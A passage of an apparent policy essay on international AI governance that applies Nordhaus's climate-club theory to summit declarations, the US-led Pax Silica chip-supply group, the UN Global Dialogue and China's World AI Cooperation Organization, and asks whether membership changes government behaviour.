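| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Co-hosted in 2024 |

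A country's size explains little of this. Singapore, with about six million people, endorsed all five summit texts, while the United States endorsed four and Brazil, with more than 200 million people, endorsed three. Singapore's officials have done a lot of work on the subject, including leading one of the network's joint tests, which probably makes other governments want to include them. China also endorsed three texts, but it is outside both the Friends Group and the institute network, which continue to work between summits.

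### Campaigners, unions and researchers

Groups outside government can attend some of these meetings but have little say over the texts. Britain invited campaigners to Bletchley but no trade unions. India's summit was much larger, but its declaration was almost finished by the time the summit opened. Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, held a summit in Washington in June 2026 for technology companies, investors, business executives and officials, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

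Campaigners have had more influence after the summits than during them. PauseAI UK could quote the Seoul pledge against Google because the companies had published it and parts of it were precise. The New Delhi declaration contained nothing that a campaign group could use this way, even if the group had attended the summit.

### What exclusion costs

A country with no frontier developer seems to lose very little by not endorsing a text that brings no money, market access or technology. Brazil endorsed neither Seoul text but endorsed the Paris statement nine months later. The United States and Britain refused the Paris statement without visible harm. Countries also get much of what the summits produce without joining. Anyone can read the International AI Safety Report, the network's testing guidance and the companies' safety frameworks. When a company fixes a weakness that the British institute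 found, its users in every country benefit.

Being left out has some disadvantages. The network's joint tests covered at most ten languages, and a country outside the network is more likely to receive models whose safeguards nobody has tested in its own language. Companies in at least ten Friends Group countries cannot report under the Hiroshima code, although their governments support it. The G7 limited its October 2026 talks on frontier model security to its members and the OECD. If a new model made it much easier to attack banks, a finance ministry left out of those talks might find out later than Italy's or Canada's.

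When an agreement brings nothing tangible, taking part mostly gives officials information and contacts. Kenya has probably gained more than most countries, because it helped to write and run tests of AI agents alongside governments with far larger budgets. Endorsing the New Delhi declaration brought governments no comparable benefit.

People can also object that exclusion is unfair, whatever its effects. That is a good argument, but it is not a reason to think that joining changes how a government behaves.

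### Clubs that keep something back

Economists have a theory of when membership changes behaviour. They call a group a "club" if it reserves some benefit for its members. William Nordhaus applied the idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so each country would rather let the others do it. Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from countries that stay out.

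Suppose there are ten identical countries, and that cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to each of the ten, including itself. Nine have already joined the club, and the tenth is deciding whether to join.

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from all the cuts | 30 | 27 |
| Cost of its own cuts | −10 | 0 |
| Result without a tariff | 20 | 27 |
| Loss from a tariff on outsiders | 0 | −9 |
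| Result with the tariff | 20 | 18 |

The tariff makes each country better off joining. Without it, the tenth country stays out and still benefits from the others' cuts. The other nine face the same choice, so the club collapses.

More generally, let *k* be what it costs a country to meet the club's conditions, *b* what the country gets back from its own effort, and *r* the value of the benefit that the club reserves for members. The club changes the country's conduct only if

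*b* < *k* < *b* + *r*

If *k* is below *b*, the country would have acted anyway. If *k* is above *b* + *r*, it stays out. In the example, *b* is 3, *k* is 10 and *b* + *r* is 12. If the club asked for cuts twice as deep, at twice the cost and benefit, *b* would be 6, *k* would be 20 and *b* + *r* would be 15, so the same tariff would no longer be enough.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions and found the same pattern. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions hardly cut emissions, but small tariffs could hold together a large coalition that made deep cuts. The theory assumes, however, that members will impose the tariff. A member that would lose an important supplier has a reason to ask for an exception, and each exception lowers *r*.

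For the summit declarations, both *r* and *k* are close to zero. Governments lose almost nothing by staying out and give up almost nothing by joining, so India could collect 92 endorsers without changing what any of them did.

### Pax Silica

The United States has a benefit it can withhold, because American companies design most of the chips that train the leading AI models. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is therefore the best available test of the theory. Some observers already call it a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in semiconductor supply, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

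Pax Silica's founding members were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges critics' point that Canada and Mexico are missing.

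The *Pax Silica Declaration* requires hardly anything. Signatories "encourage efforts" to work together on everything from minerals to AI models, and intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. The closest it comes to a members-only benefit is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It does not define trusted partners or state that signatories are among them. Cytera, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that the group needs a clear rule on who qualifies and clear responsibilities for members.

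The group has announced several more tangible things:

| Benefit | Position in late 2026 | Reserved for members? |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains | State Department announced its intention in March; amount appropriated unknown | Unclear |
| $50 million system for checking cargo, starting in Panama | Applications closed in August; no confirmed award by 17 November | No |
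| "Foundry School", a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University | Announced in June | Unclear |
| Economic security zone in the Philippines | Planned | For one country |
| Five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and technology security | Ten governments endorsed the plan on 15 November | Ten governments so far |

The funding details come from Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), and those about the school and the Philippine zone come from IANS's *AI security* (2026). Bean supports the group and thinks it is better placed than any rival, but found "few tangible outcomes to date".

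The group also does not reliably keep its benefits for members. The second phase of the cargo project may go to signatories or to "potential partners", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026). Bean names Indonesia as one outsider that might benefit. Indonesia is a founding member of the rival organisation that China set up in July.

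Access to chips matters far more than any of these projects, and the US government decides it through export licences, regardless of membership. Kazakhstan had to wait for a licence before it could start its first national supercomputer, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. That delay came in 2024, before Pax Silica existed. Membership did not protect access to models either. When the American export directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, users in Britain and Japan lost them along with everyone else.

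Future members may gain more. A Singapore academic predicted in Fortune (2025) that the group's growth would depend on whether it developed concrete mechanisms such as financing or shared standards. The Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026) suggested that membership could help Indian companies get preferential access to computing power, models and markets. So far this is a hope, though a reasonable one for a country that wants good relations with the main supplier.

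### Whether anyone changed a policy to join

No government is known to have changed a policy in order to join Pax Silica. The Netherlands joined during a dispute with Washington over exports of the advanced chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML, but it accepted no binding restrictions or required payments, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* notes that Dutch and Japanese export controls had already moved into line with American ones before the group existed.

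The EU was divided over joining Pax Silica. MLex's *EU splits on US-led initiative* reported that governments were weighing access to AI chips against the bloc's independence. The European Commission signed in June 2026, shortly after adopting a package of measures on technological sovereignty, and does not seem to have given anything up by doing so. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature as a contribution to technological sovereignty.

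India signed on to Pax Silica during the New Delhi summit in February. The Takshashila analyst had predicted that India would join once it had a trade deal with the United States, so any concessions it made were probably part of that deal. If so, membership resulted from better relations with the United States rather than causing them.

The closest thing to a change in conduct came from a company, the Abu Dhabi AI developer G42. In February 2026 it announced an assurance framework designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). G42 depends on American chips, which gave it good reason to show that it could safeguard them. The theory says a club should work this way, but Washington would presumably have wanted similar assurances without Pax Silica.

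Kazakhstan signed the declaration in June and joined the Chinese organisation three weeks later, which is roughly the opposite of what a club would want. In August Reuters obtained a draft American letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Pax Silica*. The draft tells countries that they cannot belong to both groups: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not find out when the State Department would send it.

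In late October Kazakhstan still belonged to both. On 2 October two Kazakh telecoms companies had signed an initial agreement with the local arm of Firebird, an American data centre developer, so Washington had not visibly punished the country for its choice. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and shutting it out would hurt American industry too. The weakness in Nordhaus's scheme is that the members most worth threatening are often those whose loss would hurt the others.

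Pax Silica is a year old and may still become a real club. The letter shows that at least some American officials want to attach a condition to membership. For now, *r* is uncertain and *k* is close to zero, so the group is hardly a test of the theory. The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed at Evian would be a better test if it ever began, because it would reserve something valuable for members.

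### The UN dialogue and the Shanghai organisation

Countries outside the small groups now have two alternatives at the UN, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. UN members agreed to create them in September 2024 and set out the terms in August 2025. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew people from more than 170 countries, nearly twice the number that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can all take part. The next dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

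The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. Like the International AI Safety Report, the summary is not allowed to make policy recommendations. The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments therefore have two scientific reports on much the same subject. The United States, which has most of the frontier developers, supports neither the UN panel nor the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report.

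The dialogue nearly solves the problem of exclusion by the standard of the 2024 finding, since at most about 20 UN members were absent. Governments that take part get a hearing but no benefit reserved for participants, and they can return the next year even if they ignore everything they hear in Geneva.

China proposed the second alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media, but *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) gives the same number and calls the agreement a treaty. China has therefore chosen a binding agreement, unlike the United States.

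We cannot tell from the organisation's form whether it will change anything. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and Xinhua's report mentions no budget, market access or shared computing power. Its main attraction may be that it gives members a voice. Kazakhstan's president told an audience in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, and RUSI says Kazakhstan belongs to both groups because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. If China later gave members cheap chips or models, its organisation would also be a club in Nordhaus's sense, and countries like Kazakhstan would find it harder to belong to both.

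### What defenders of small groups reply

Supporters of small groups can point first to their speed. The G7 published its code of conduct five months after starting the Hiroshima process, and the experts commissioned at Bletchley produced an interim report within seven months. The UN took 22 months from deciding to hold a dialogue to holding the first meeting. That difference matters because AI models change several times a year, but it matters less when governments can ignore the text that was produced quickly. A small membership also does not guarantee speed. The Council of Europe has fewer than 50 member states, and its convention is still not in force.

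They also argue that the work needs expertise that few governments have. This is true of testing frontier models, and a joint exercise with 170 participants would be unmanageable. But a government can contribute without having all of that expertise. Kenya has no institute, yet its fraud tasks improved the network's tests. The need for expertise is a good reason to keep a technical group small, but it is a weak reason to exclude outsiders from decisions about what to test.

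The most important reply is Naím's argument that a meeting of the few states that matter can achieve more than a meeting of all states. The argument is strong because the United States and China have nearly all the leading developers, and no majority at the UN can compel either of them. But it also counts against most existing small groups, because they lack one of the two countries. Pax Silica and the G7 leave out China, and the Shanghai organisation lacks the United States. Britain brought both to Bletchley but kept China out of the talks on testing. The G20 also includes both, but in 2023 its leaders promised only further discussions on governing AI internationally.
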